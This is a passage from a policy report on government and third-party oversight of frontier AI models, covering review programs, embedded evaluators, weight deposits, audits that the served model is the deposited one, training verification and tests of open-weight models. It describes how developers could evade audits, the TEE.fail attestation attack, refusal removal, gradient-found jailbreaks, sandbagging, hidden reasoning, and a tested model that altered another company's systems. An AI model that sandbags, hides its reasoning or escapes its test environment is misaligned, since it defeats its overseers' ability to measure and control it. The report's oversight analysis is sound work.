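Executive Order 14409 added a second voluntary route in June 2026. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building counts as a "covered frontier model". If it does, the developer can give the government access and help choose the trusted partners that will get the model early so they can strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure.

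The order sets a maximum of 30 days but no minimum, so a developer could comply by giving the government two days of access. By Brundage and colleagues' estimate, even the full 30 days would be too short for sophisticated elicitation through an API. The access period also comes before the release to trusted partners, which may be some time before the public release.

The threshold depends only on cyber capability, so a model that was exceptionally good at designing pathogens but only average at hacking would not qualify. CAISI's agreements are broader in this respect, covering national security risks in general.

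The order requires protections for confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property, but it creates no rights enforceable in court against the government. If an official leaked a model's architecture, the developer would have to rely on another law or a separate contract. The Congressional Research Service notes that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems could attract attackers. It also expects participating companies to face more probing questions about architecture, training data and safety tests.

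The order bars mandatory licensing, preclearance or permit requirements for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing a model. Officials still have leverage through contracts, research funding and export controls, and they have already used it to influence releases.

The order gave agencies 60 days to design the framework, and the White House said they finished on time. It has published neither the framework nor a list of the models likely to qualify. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* cites Politico's reporting that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. They asked to keep running A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product, without government interference during development, and the White House agreed.

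The government has good reason to keep its test questions secret, since a published hacking benchmark would help attackers choose and improve their tools, but it could still publish the rules. On August 3, five Democratic senators asked the administration to explain how it would classify models, which agencies would decide, whether outside experts would take part and how a developer could appeal. They wanted an unclassified answer within 30 days.

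Conner listed among the open questions whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with other governments. If it does, Britain's AI Security Institute could lose its access to unreleased American models, and the EU's AI Office might have to rely on its legal powers.

No published part of the framework requires developers to hand over weights. The order refers only to "access", which could mean anything from an API account to a full copy of the weights. Until the framework is public, outsiders can't rule out that a participant has supplied a copy.

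### Why the review apparently leaves out open-weight models

Hess reported that the federal review exempts open-weight models made by US companies. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, thinks the exemption also covers the Chinese open models that many American companies use. He attributes the exemption partly to a campaign by the chipmaker Nvidia and a new lobbying group, the Little Tech Association, in response to suggestions from some officials that the government might restrict Chinese open models. He thinks the campaign was right to oppose a ban on open models, but that these models should not be exempt from review.

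His best example concerns Meta. During a cybersecurity test, an outside testing company's mistake allowed Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 to reach the internet, where it altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2, which would apparently take that model out of the review. Publishing the weights doesn't make the model less likely to behave the same way.

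The usual argument for the exclusion is that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless because users can remove them, sometimes within minutes. MacCarthy replies that people can also get around a closed model's safeguards, for example by fine-tuning it. They can, though it is usually harder when the developer controls the servers. A better reply is that the order's tests measure what a model can do in cyberattacks, and that ability remains after someone removes the safeguards. Testing an open model's underlying abilities before release is therefore more important when its safeguards are easy to remove.

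Deciding what officials should do with a bad result is harder. MacCarthy would ban dangerous open models and enforce the ban through hosting sites such as Hugging Face and cloud companies such as Amazon. This would keep ordinary businesses from using a banned model, but he concedes that American law can't easily reach companies and computers abroad. He wants an agreement with China to fill that gap.

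### Evaluators inside the companies

Some outside evaluators now work on developers' premises. In early 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) explains that each company gave it access to its most capable internal models and to the raw text in which those models reason before answering. METR needed the companies' approval to disclose any non-public information.

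In September, six AI companies and President Trump signed an accord on "super intelligence", which Mascellino (2026) described in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting "employee-like" access. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the organizations that would work inside the company.

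The terms differ a good deal. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes the terms at Anthropic. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) and *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (Transluce) cover two of the four arrangements at OpenAI, and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes further details.

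| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Internal tools, much like those of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data, test results, monitoring systems and staff | A handful of models, selected alignment tests, transcripts and safety documents |
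| Limits on publication | Anthropic can remove sensitive information in preset categories and decides what falls into them | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
| What the evaluator may reveal about the limits | Whether redactions affected its conclusions | How redactions affected its conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and whether redactions affected its conclusions |

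Apollo also can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can confirm it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is probably the most serious of these limits. Anyone can test a released model, but the public has almost no other way to learn about a model that never leaves the company. Transluce will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone outside the company's management will at least see them.

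Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised employee-level access in September. Mowshowitz argues that the November program does not keep that promise, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers agree. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce can request more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it and must also approve the staff Transluce sends.

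Anthropic's terms for outside evaluators improved between two METR reviews published two weeks apart. For the first, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal risk report. They disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed the entire review, though it removed nothing. For the second, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the company shared much more non-public data and had a right to redact. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Evaluators working under these terms can therefore publish significant disagreements.

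The evaluator still can't make the company do anything. Anthropic compares its arrangement with resident bank examiners, but a bank can't dismiss its examiners. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has, and that METR is too small for the job and too close to the people it evaluates. He quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies.

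Money could also compromise evaluators. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* states that it accepts no payment for its evaluations, although companies give it free access to their models. Transluce is not taking payment for its pilot either, but Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, and acknowledged that no standards yet exist for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic planned to propose by December 15 how governments could support embedded evaluators.

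Evaluators inside a company may have more direct access to the weights than government testers. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI as offering assessors access to checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. METR will use checkpoints to look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. But Transluce's staff will work on devices and infrastructure that OpenAI supplies, and none of the published terms let an evaluator keep a copy of the weights.

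### What a stored copy would add

Embedded evaluators can learn things that a stored copy of a model would not reveal. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that some of the most severe risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, often long before release. Other risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place the model runs. An authority that held only the released weights would miss both kinds of risk.

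However, a stored copy of a model can remain available for years after evaluators leave. Suppose a developer starts using a new model internally in May, releases a slightly different version in July and replaces it in October. In December, investigators learn that the internal version broke into another company's computers in June.

CAISI may have tested the model before release, but its records would show only how the model responded to those tests. Any evaluators working inside the company in June might have seen the logs, if their agreement allowed it. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the Energy Department could demand the weights in December, but the bill does not require developers to keep old versions, so the May version might no longer exist. Even a copy deposited at release would be the July version, which might behave differently.

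A deposit would be useful in this investigation only if it included the versions the company used internally and the custodian kept each one after newer versions arrived. Weekly copies of a trillion-parameter model, at two terabytes each, would take up only 104 terabytes a year. Protecting all those copies from thieves would cost more than storing them.

An old copy is much less useful for overseeing the current service. METR lists evaluations of OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November and GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. An authority that had received only GPT-5 would have been at least two models behind within eleven months. If it relied on tests of that copy to judge the current product, it could easily miss a new danger or order the company to fix a problem that no longer existed. It would probably learn more about current risks from a month inside the company than from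 a year-old copy.

Without a copy of the model, testers partly depend on the developer's cooperation, even when they have legal powers. The Commission can fine a provider for shutting out the AI Office, but the office still can't test the model until the provider grants access. If a working copy were already in storage, the office could start testing the same day. A second team could also use that copy to check the first team's results. EconoTimes reported that Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, said reproducing a test may require access to the weights.

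A custodian independent of the developer would not necessarily report independently, though. If it were a government agency, officials could decide which results to publish and classify the rest. An embedded evaluator with the right to publish might tell the public more, even with some redactions.

A less intrusive option would be to require developers to keep every version they use, file a hash of each with the regulator, and let investigators examine those versions after an incident. The weights would stay with the developer, and if it later substituted a different version, the hash would no longer match. This would preserve the weights almost as reliably as a deposit, as long as the developer survived and obeyed the law. A separate copy would be most valuable if the developer had closed, refused to let investigators in, or deleted the version they needed.

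## Checking that the deposited model is the one in use

A regulator can hold an exact copy of a model without knowing whether the developer is using that model to answer the public's questions. If the custodian hashes the deposited file in December and gets the same 64 characters as in July, the file hasn't changed. But users send their questions to the developer's servers, and the deposited file's hash doesn't show which file those servers have loaded.

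Asking the developer for a fresh hash of the weights every morning wouldn't help much, because the developer could resend the old one. An inspector who watched the hash being computed in the data center would learn that the right file was on a disk there, but not that the service was using it.

### Honest changes that break the match

Suppose a developer deposits a trillion-parameter model that takes up two terabytes, then rounds each weight from 16 bits to 4 to cut running costs. This rounding, called quantization, shrinks the file to about half a terabyte and gives it a completely different hash, although most users would notice little difference. Further training also changes the hash, whether it corrects a minor habit or removes the model's refusals.

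Routing, like a new system prompt, can change the answers users get without changing the hash of the weights. A service might send easy questions to a cheaper model and hard ones to the deposited model. The file on the servers could then match the deposit exactly, even if the deposited model answered only a tenth of the questions.

The developer can solve the compression problem by also depositing the compressed file or the exact recipe for making it, but published recipes tend to be incomplete. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) describes an attempt to recreate the compressed models in four public repositories from what their publishers had disclosed. None of the files in a common 4-bit format matched the published versions. Once the researchers supplied two missing details about how the files had been built, seven of eight matched bit for bit. Huawei's inspectors faced a similar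 problem with many more settings to track down.

### Why identical weights give different answers

One check is to put the same question to the live service and the deposited copy and compare the answers. A language model writes one token at a time. It scores every possible next token, and the service picks one, usually with some randomness. When the temperature setting is zero, the service always picks the highest-scoring token, so two copies of a model should give identical answers.

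In practice, copies of the same model often don't give identical answers to the same question. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, sent 100 questions to commercial services running two open-weight models and to their own copies of those models. The services' answers never exactly matched those of the local copies.

Part of the cause is that floating-point arithmetic keeps a fixed number of digits and rounds off the rest, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an example. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it returns 0, because rounding removes the 0.1 in the first step. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it returns 0.1.

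For every token, an AI chip does many additions, each involving thousands of numbers. It processes requests from different users in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions, which slightly changes the totals. A user's answer therefore depends slightly on how busy the service is. When two tokens have almost equal scores, these tiny differences can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then follows from a different word. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a model received the same prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different responses.

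Engineers can remove most of this variation by writing software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, but this requires new low-level programs and more maintenance, according to *LLM-42* (2026). They can also calculate with 32-bit numbers, which take twice as much memory as 16-bit ones. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that this brought the variation close to zero across 12 combinations of chip type, chip count and batch size. A regulator that requires neither method has to tolerate some differences, so a dishonest developer can try to keep its changes to the model small enough to pass.

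### Comparing patterns of answers

An auditor can compare many answers instead of expecting any single pair to match. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) used this approach on 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models. Eleven produced a different distribution of answers than the weights Meta had released.

Newer tests are very cheap. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, check companies that resell access to other developers' models. They ask a model to choose from a short list of numbers, letters or colors, because models differ in which options they pick most often. The auditor sends the service five of these prompts, 50 times each, and compares the choices with 1,000 stored answers per prompt from a trusted source. For the four models they studied most closely, the test reached the right verdict more than 99.5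 percent of the time. The 250 requests cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents.

They treat the original developer's API as the trusted source and check the reseller against it. A regulator would be checking the original developer, so it would need another trusted source of answers for comparison. For a closed model, a deposited copy that the custodian can run would be that source.

The custodian would also need the service's current system prompt and settings, because the test often reported a different model when Miao and colleagues changed only a model's instructions. With OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, every large change, such as adding a persona, set off an alarm in every audit. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and DeepSeek Flash still passed every audit after some of the large changes. A single failure should lead to further investigation rather than a fine, because the test allows a false alarm rate of about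 5 percent, and an honest developer tested every day would fail about 18 times a year.

Small or occasional substitutions are much harder to detect. Cai and colleagues trained software to distinguish the answers of full models from those of compressed versions, and it did no better than guessing. They also tried the kind of test that Gao and colleagues had used, which did little better than chance when only 20 percent of the answers came from the compressed version. Few customers ask for a random color 50 times, so a developer could also recognize the audit and send those requests to the deposited model.

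A regulator without a deposited copy of the model can still check whether the service has changed. It could record a chatbot's answers when it approves the service and ask the same questions later, which would help the CAC notice if a company replaced its model after filing. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a way to do this using only the answers, at a thirtieth of the cost of the next-cheapest such method. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) instead uses the probabilities that some services report for each token, but only 23 percent of the reachable services on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned them.

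### Re-running real requests on the deposited copy

A custodian with a working copy can check individual responses. Karvonen and colleagues take advantage of the fact that the randomness in a model's answers comes from a number called a seed. Anyone with the same seed can reproduce the same random choices. Applied to a deposit, their method would work as follows:

1. The developer records each prompt, response and seed, together with the settings it used.
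2. The auditor selects some of the responses.
3. The custodian feeds each prompt and its finished response into the deposited copy, which calculates the token it would have chosen at every position.
4. The auditor measures how far the developer's tokens differ from those choices.

When the developer is honest, more than 98 percent of the tokens match exactly, and the rest are usually near ties between candidate tokens. With 300 tokens of output, the method distinguished a model from its 4-bit version almost perfectly. Detecting subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. The developer does almost no extra computing, and checking a response takes the custodian less computing than generating it took, because a model can process finished text three to five times as fast as it generates new text.

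The tests used models with 8 billion and 30 billion parameters, far smaller than frontier models. When the auditor's chips differed from the provider's, the method worked less well on the larger model and missed some of the smallest changes. The custodian should therefore use the same kind of hardware as the developer if it can. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) provides some evidence that the approach could work on a large commercial service. It reports that thousands of fixed-seed responses from OpenAI's API differed at only a few positions.

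The method relies heavily on the developer's records, which have to include everything the model received, such as the system prompt and any search results. The developer also has to fix the seed in advance, or it could try many seeds until one made another model's answer look plausible. And the records contain users' private conversations. An auditor could use invented prompts instead, but the developer might recognize them. A better compromise may be to run the deposited copy on a sealed machine that reports only the scores.

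### How many responses to check

Suppose a developer secretly uses another model for 1 percent of its responses. If an auditor picks a response at random, there is a 99 percent chance that it came from the right model. The chance that 300 random picks all did is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. If each check is reliable, the auditor will therefore catch at least one substitution with a probability of

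1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95.

The same 300 checks are enough whether the service answers a hundred thousand requests a day or a billion. But if the developer uses a different model for only one response in 10,000, the auditor needs about 30,000 checks. A developer that gave a special version to one small customer could easily fall below that rate, so the auditor should sample important customers and internal users separately.

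Unreliable checks weaken the result in two ways. If each check misses half of the substitutions, the chance of catching at least one in 300 checks falls from 95 to 78 percent, and the auditor needs about 600 checks to get back to 95. False alarms are a bigger problem. If each check wrongly flags 1 percent of genuine responses, an honest developer will trigger about three alarms in 300 checks, and a dishonest one about six. Telling the two developers apart with 95 percent confidence would take roughly 1,500 checks, or a more careful second test of every flagged response.

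This arithmetic doesn't apply if the developer chooses the sample, because the developer can hand over 300 genuine responses and the auditor will catch nothing.

The developer can file a hash of each day's complete log before the auditor announces which responses to check, so that any later change to the log can be detected. The auditor's choice also has to be unpredictable. *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) examines a scheme in which a formula uses the developer's own records to select the sample. A dishonest developer can falsify the records, see which parts the formula selects and try again until the sample misses the false part. With GPT-2, a small older model, each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds. Lim and Yong therefore require a random number from an outside source, such as a public one, that nobody can know until the developer has committed to its records.

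The developer could still leave the substituted responses out of the log. Auditors can test for this by buying access through ordinary accounts and checking that their own requests appear.

### Attestation by secure hardware

Secure hardware can link the deposited file to the live service more directly. Some processors run programs in a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, designed to keep the machine's operator from reading or altering them. When a program starts, the hardware hashes it and signs the hash with a key the manufacturer built into the chip. A regulator can check this signed statement, called an attestation, remotely.

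For an AI service, the protected program would also hash the weights as it loaded them and sign every answer. A regulator could compare that hash with the hash of the deposited weights and confirm that a given answer came from the deposited model. The regulator would first have to inspect the program, because an attestation identifies the software but doesn't show that it works as the developer claims.

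The slowdown from confidential computing is now fairly small. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran models on a server with eight Nvidia B200 chips. Turning on the protection slowed well-configured services by about 1 to 3 percent and training by 10 to 13 percent, although unsuitable settings could slow a service by 30 to 40 percent. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field, but Cai and colleagues also measured a loss of just under 3 percent on a busy server, using an older chip and a small model.

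As recently as April, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) described the technology as limited to one AI chip at a time, which would have ruled out frontier models. The eight B200s have about 1.5 terabytes of usable memory in total, so a trillion-parameter model fits at one byte per weight but not at two. Asad and Grunseid did not measure several servers working together, which frontier training requires, or test whether the protection is secure.

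Attestation's main weakness is physical access to the hardware. SecurityWeek reported on TEE.fail, an attack in which researchers placed a device between a computer's processor and its memory and extracted the secret keys used to sign attestations. Someone with those keys can run AI programs outside the protected area while appearing to run them inside it. Intel (2025) responded that its protection is not meant to cover physical attacks of this kind.

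*TEE Anchor* (2026) points out that machines in tightly guarded data centers are harder to attack in this way. This should reassure a customer worried about intruders, but it is less reassuring to a regulator, because the company it is checking may own the data center and employ the guards. The regulator would want tamper-evident seals and surprise inspections, or a data center run by someone else.

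Attestation also covers only the servers that provide it. A developer could keep a few attested servers for auditors and send everyone else to ordinary ones. Signing every answer would let any customer check for this, but developers would have to use suitable hardware throughout the service.

### Mathematical proofs of an answer

Cryptography could remove the need to trust either the chipmaker or the data center. The developer first commits to a set of weights, much as it would by filing a hash. It can then attach a proof to each answer showing that those weights produced the answer from the user's prompt. Anyone can check the proof without having the weights, and a "zero-knowledge" proof reveals nothing about them.

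These proofs are very slow to produce. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual overhead at 1,000 times the original calculation or more. Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2024 system that needed 803 seconds to prove one token of output from a model with 13 billion parameters. At that rate, proving a 2,000-token answer would take more than 18 days.

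Lim and Yong save time by proving only part of the calculation. They divided a run of Llama-2-70B into 163 pieces and proved five of them: the first, the last and three chosen at random from the rest. The proof took 21 minutes to produce and 46 seconds to check. But if one of the 161 pieces between the first and last is false, the chance that the sample includes it is 3 in 161, or slightly under 2 percent. It would take 160 independent audits to have a 95 percent chance of sampling the false piece at least once, assuming the same fault was present each time.

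Their proof also applies to a converted model that uses simpler arithmetic than the original. In their test, the two versions ranked the same next token first only about 85 percent of the time. Unless the developer serves the converted model to the public, the proof doesn't show how the service produced its answer.

Anchuri and colleagues cut the proving time to milliseconds by checking a random path through the network instead of every calculation. In their experiments, the method always caught models that behaved very differently from the right one. It gives a weaker guarantee against small changes, and the values it reveals leak some information about the model.

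Re-running sampled responses would be more cost-effective than using proofs for a regulator that already holds the weights. Proofs would be more valuable where a developer refuses to deposit its weights, if researchers can make the proofs fast enough.

### Checking how the developer trained the model

A regulator may also want to verify claims about training, for example that the developer used fewer than 10²⁶ operations or didn't train on hospital records. It can't verify either claim from the final weights, so it needs records made during training.

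*Proof-of-Learning* (2021) introduced an early scheme for this. The developer saves checkpoints during training and records which data it used between them. An auditor loads one checkpoint, repeats the training up to the next one and compares the result with the saved checkpoint. The two rarely match exactly because of rounding differences, so the auditor accepts a close match. The scheme assumes that faking such a record would take at least as much computing as real training.

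That assumption did not hold up. *SciCheck* (2026) cites later work showing that a cheat can build a record that passes the check for less than the cost of honest training. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) explains that if a forgery succeeded, two records with different data would lead to the same final model, so the model would seem both trained and not trained on the same document. A regulator checking whether the training data included hospital records could not rely on either training record.

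Newer schemes make developers commit to their records before learning what the auditor will check. Under *OVIG* (2026), the developer files a single hash covering all of its checkpoints, and the auditor then replays randomly chosen intervals, so the developer can't swap a checkpoint after learning which ones will be checked. Without the replay, the hash proves much less. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) describes a training ledger built from similar commitments and acknowledges that the ledger shows whether anyone altered the records, but not whether the training happened as stated.

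Replaying part of a frontier training run would be expensive but possible. Suppose the developer used 10²⁶ operations and divided the run into 10,000 intervals, of which the auditor replays 100 chosen at random. With 1,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, this would take almost twelve days. If the developer had faked 5 percent of the intervals, the auditor would very probably notice, since the chance of picking at least one of them is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.994. But if the developer had secretly added the hospital records in a single interval, the auditor would have only a 1 percent chance of picking it.

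Storage is another obstacle. For a trillion-parameter model, 10,000 checkpoints of two terabytes each would take up 20,000 terabytes, not counting other values needed to resume training. *SciCheck* reduces this by choosing segments during training and discarding the rest, but the auditor would have to be involved from the start and could not go back to a discarded segment after an accident.

Researchers are trying to reduce the computation the checks require. *Training Witnesses* (2026) proposes a record that an auditor can verify with much less work than repeating the training run, although the work still grows with the length of training. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) uses zero-knowledge proofs, which took between 16 and 131 seconds for a 512-token sample on models of up to 13 billion parameters. At 131 seconds per sample, covering 15 trillion training tokens would take more than 100,000 years on the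 same equipment, so these proofs are practical only for small samples.

Even a perfect replay covers only the training that the developer recorded. It can support a claim that the developer used *at least* a certain amount of computing power, but showing that a model falls below a legal threshold requires evidence that the developer used *no more than* a certain amount. The developer could have left out an earlier run, or used another model to write the training data.

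To rule out the use of a model that wasn't deposited, a regulator would have to monitor the hardware. Chips could count their own operations, according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025). *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests devices that record random samples of the data passing between servers, and *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a gateway meant to show that a cluster ran no undeclared work. The gateway is still a schematic design. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimated that having chips log snapshots of a model's weights would be feasible in one to five years. None of these methods would detect training in a data center that the regulator didn't know about.

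### What a regulator could check

| Claim | Can a regulator check it? | Method and main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has altered the deposited file | Now | Compare its hash with the original |
| A compressed file came from the deposited weights | Now | Repeat the compression, using the complete recipe |
| The service isn't using an entirely different model | Now | Compare patterns of answers, if the developer doesn't recognize the audit |
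| At least 99% of responses come from the deposited model | Now, with the developer's cooperation | Re-run a random sample, using complete logs and fixed seeds |
| The developer really carried out most of the training it recorded | Now in principle, at high cost | Replay random intervals between checkpoints that the developer committed to in advance |
| A particular answer came from the deposited weights | With new hardware | Attestation on every server, if the operator can't tamper with the chips |
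| A known data center did no undeclared training | With new hardware | Operation counters and network monitoring, which still need development |
| Every answer from a frontier model is genuine, without trusting hardware or holding the weights | Not yet | Full cryptographic proofs are too slow |
| The developer never trained on a particular document | Not yet | Replaying a sample can miss it, and records can leave it out |
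| The developer did no training at an unknown site | Not yet | The regulator would first have to find the site |

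## What an authority can learn by testing a deposited model

If a custodian has the right weights and everything needed to run them, its testers can question the model, alter it, watch its internal calculations and repeat a test as often as they like, without the developer seeing any of it.

### What testers can do with the weights

A model that refuses to write an attack program may still be able to write one, so testers will probably want to remove its refusals first. To do this, they run one set of prompts that the model refuses and another that it answers, and record its activations, the intermediate numbers it calculates for each token. Refused prompts tend to shift the activations in a common direction. If testers edit the weights to cancel that direction, the model mostly stops refusing. Engineers call this "abliteration", and it takes very little computing.

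A model might also hold back by answering poorly instead of refusing. Testers can check for this by training it further on a few hundred worked examples. If its score on a set of hacking problems then rises from 10 to 60 percent, it probably had most of the ability already, because a few hundred examples are too few to teach the subject. If the same gain takes a million examples, the testers have probably taught it something new. A thief could do this training too, so a regulator should also record how much the training cost.

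Having the weights makes it easier to find prompts that get past a model's defenses. Through an API, a tester has to guess at wordings and see how the model responds. With the weights, a computer can calculate how a small change to each part of the prompt would affect the chance of a forbidden answer, and keep changing the prompt until it works. The resulting prompt may be gibberish that no human tester would have tried.

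Testing in private also keeps the test questions secret. If a tester sends them through the developer's API, the developer can read them all and could train its next model on them. A custodian can reuse the same questions for years, and can retest an old model when better tools appear.

### Is an API enough?

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argued that auditors need more than API access. At the time, as far as the public knew, outside auditors of the leading closed models had mostly just questioned them. Casper and colleagues pointed out that a model has too many possible inputs to try them all, so auditors have to guess which ones matter and can easily miss a backdoor. When a chatbot refuses a request, they can't tell whether the model or a filter was responsible. A developer that knows the test questions can also fix the model's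 answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

However, this is a stronger argument for deep access than for deposits. Casper and colleagues also describe "de facto white-box" access, in which auditors can run any process on a model, including further training, but can't copy its weights. By their comparison, this permits every testing technique that a full copy does. A deposit would mainly add the freedom to test without the developer's cooperation. It would also leave out what they call "outside-the-box" information, such as the training data and the developer's own test results, which auditors need to trace a problem to its cause.

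*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats questioning the model as the minimum for any informative audit. It argues that questioning carries less risk than deeper access and shows how the system would behave in practice. This is a good reason to test the live service as well as the deposit.

An API can now reveal more than it could in 2024, because developers give CAISI versions of their models with reduced safeguards. But auditors often rely on reading a model's written reasoning, which may be getting less informative. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. As models improve at this, testers who can see only text will miss more, which strengthens the case for letting them examine the activations.

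### How governments test open-weight models

The closest public evidence on testing a deposited model comes from open-weight models, because a government can download their weights and test them as freely as it could test a deposited model. CAISI has published a series of evaluations of open-weight models.

| Model | Published | What CAISI tested | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | 19 benchmarks, with four American models for comparison | The best American model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks |
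| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | Eight capability benchmarks, and political questions in four languages | A modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | Nine benchmarks in five fields | About eight months behind the American frontier |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Nine capability benchmarks, plus tests of hijacking and refusals | Similar to GPT-5.2, released six months earlier |
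| Kimi K3, jointly with Britain's AI Security Institute | July 2026 | Two cyber tests | Better than GLM-5.2, well below the frontier |

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) explains the procedure in the most detail. Z.ai, a company in Beijing, released the model on June 16. CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers, without using Z.ai's API. It chose a version that stores each weight in 8 bits because Z.ai seemed to use that version for its own customers. It then repeated two of Z.ai's published tests to check that it had set up the model correctly.

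One of the cyber tests, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model must build the most powerful attack it can. GLM-5.2 earned 21.4 percent of the available marks, compared with 57.2 percent for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's openly malicious requests, but in a separate check on ten ExploitBench tasks, it never refused to work on an attack.

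DeepSeek's own results suggested that DeepSeek V4 Pro was as good as American models released about two months earlier, but CAISI tested the model independently and put the gap at about eight months. Its tests included a private benchmark of its own. CAISI had committed to the set of benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't choose them to make the model look bad.

CAISI estimates these gaps with a method that examiners use to compare students who have answered different questions. The method gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model succeeds with probability

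p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

On the scale CAISI publishes, a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task where DeepSeek had an even chance, GPT-5.5 would therefore have odds of about 14 to 1, or a 93 percent chance. Comparing DeepSeek's score with those of earlier American models gives its lag behind them in months.

CAISI's early evaluations also covered politics. In 2025, it reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. It later tested Kimi K2 Thinking in several languages and found that the model agreed with about 26 percent of the party's talking points in Chinese but only 7 percent in English. The 2026 reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 do not include this test. When CAISI published the 2025 evaluation, the Secretary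 of Commerce used it to declare that "American AI dominates", which gives readers some reason to want a second opinion on CAISI's results.

### What the British tests add

In July, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with earlier closed models. The institute gave each model 70 short tasks, from beginner to expert level, with five attempts at each and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older. CAISI had also matched GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6.

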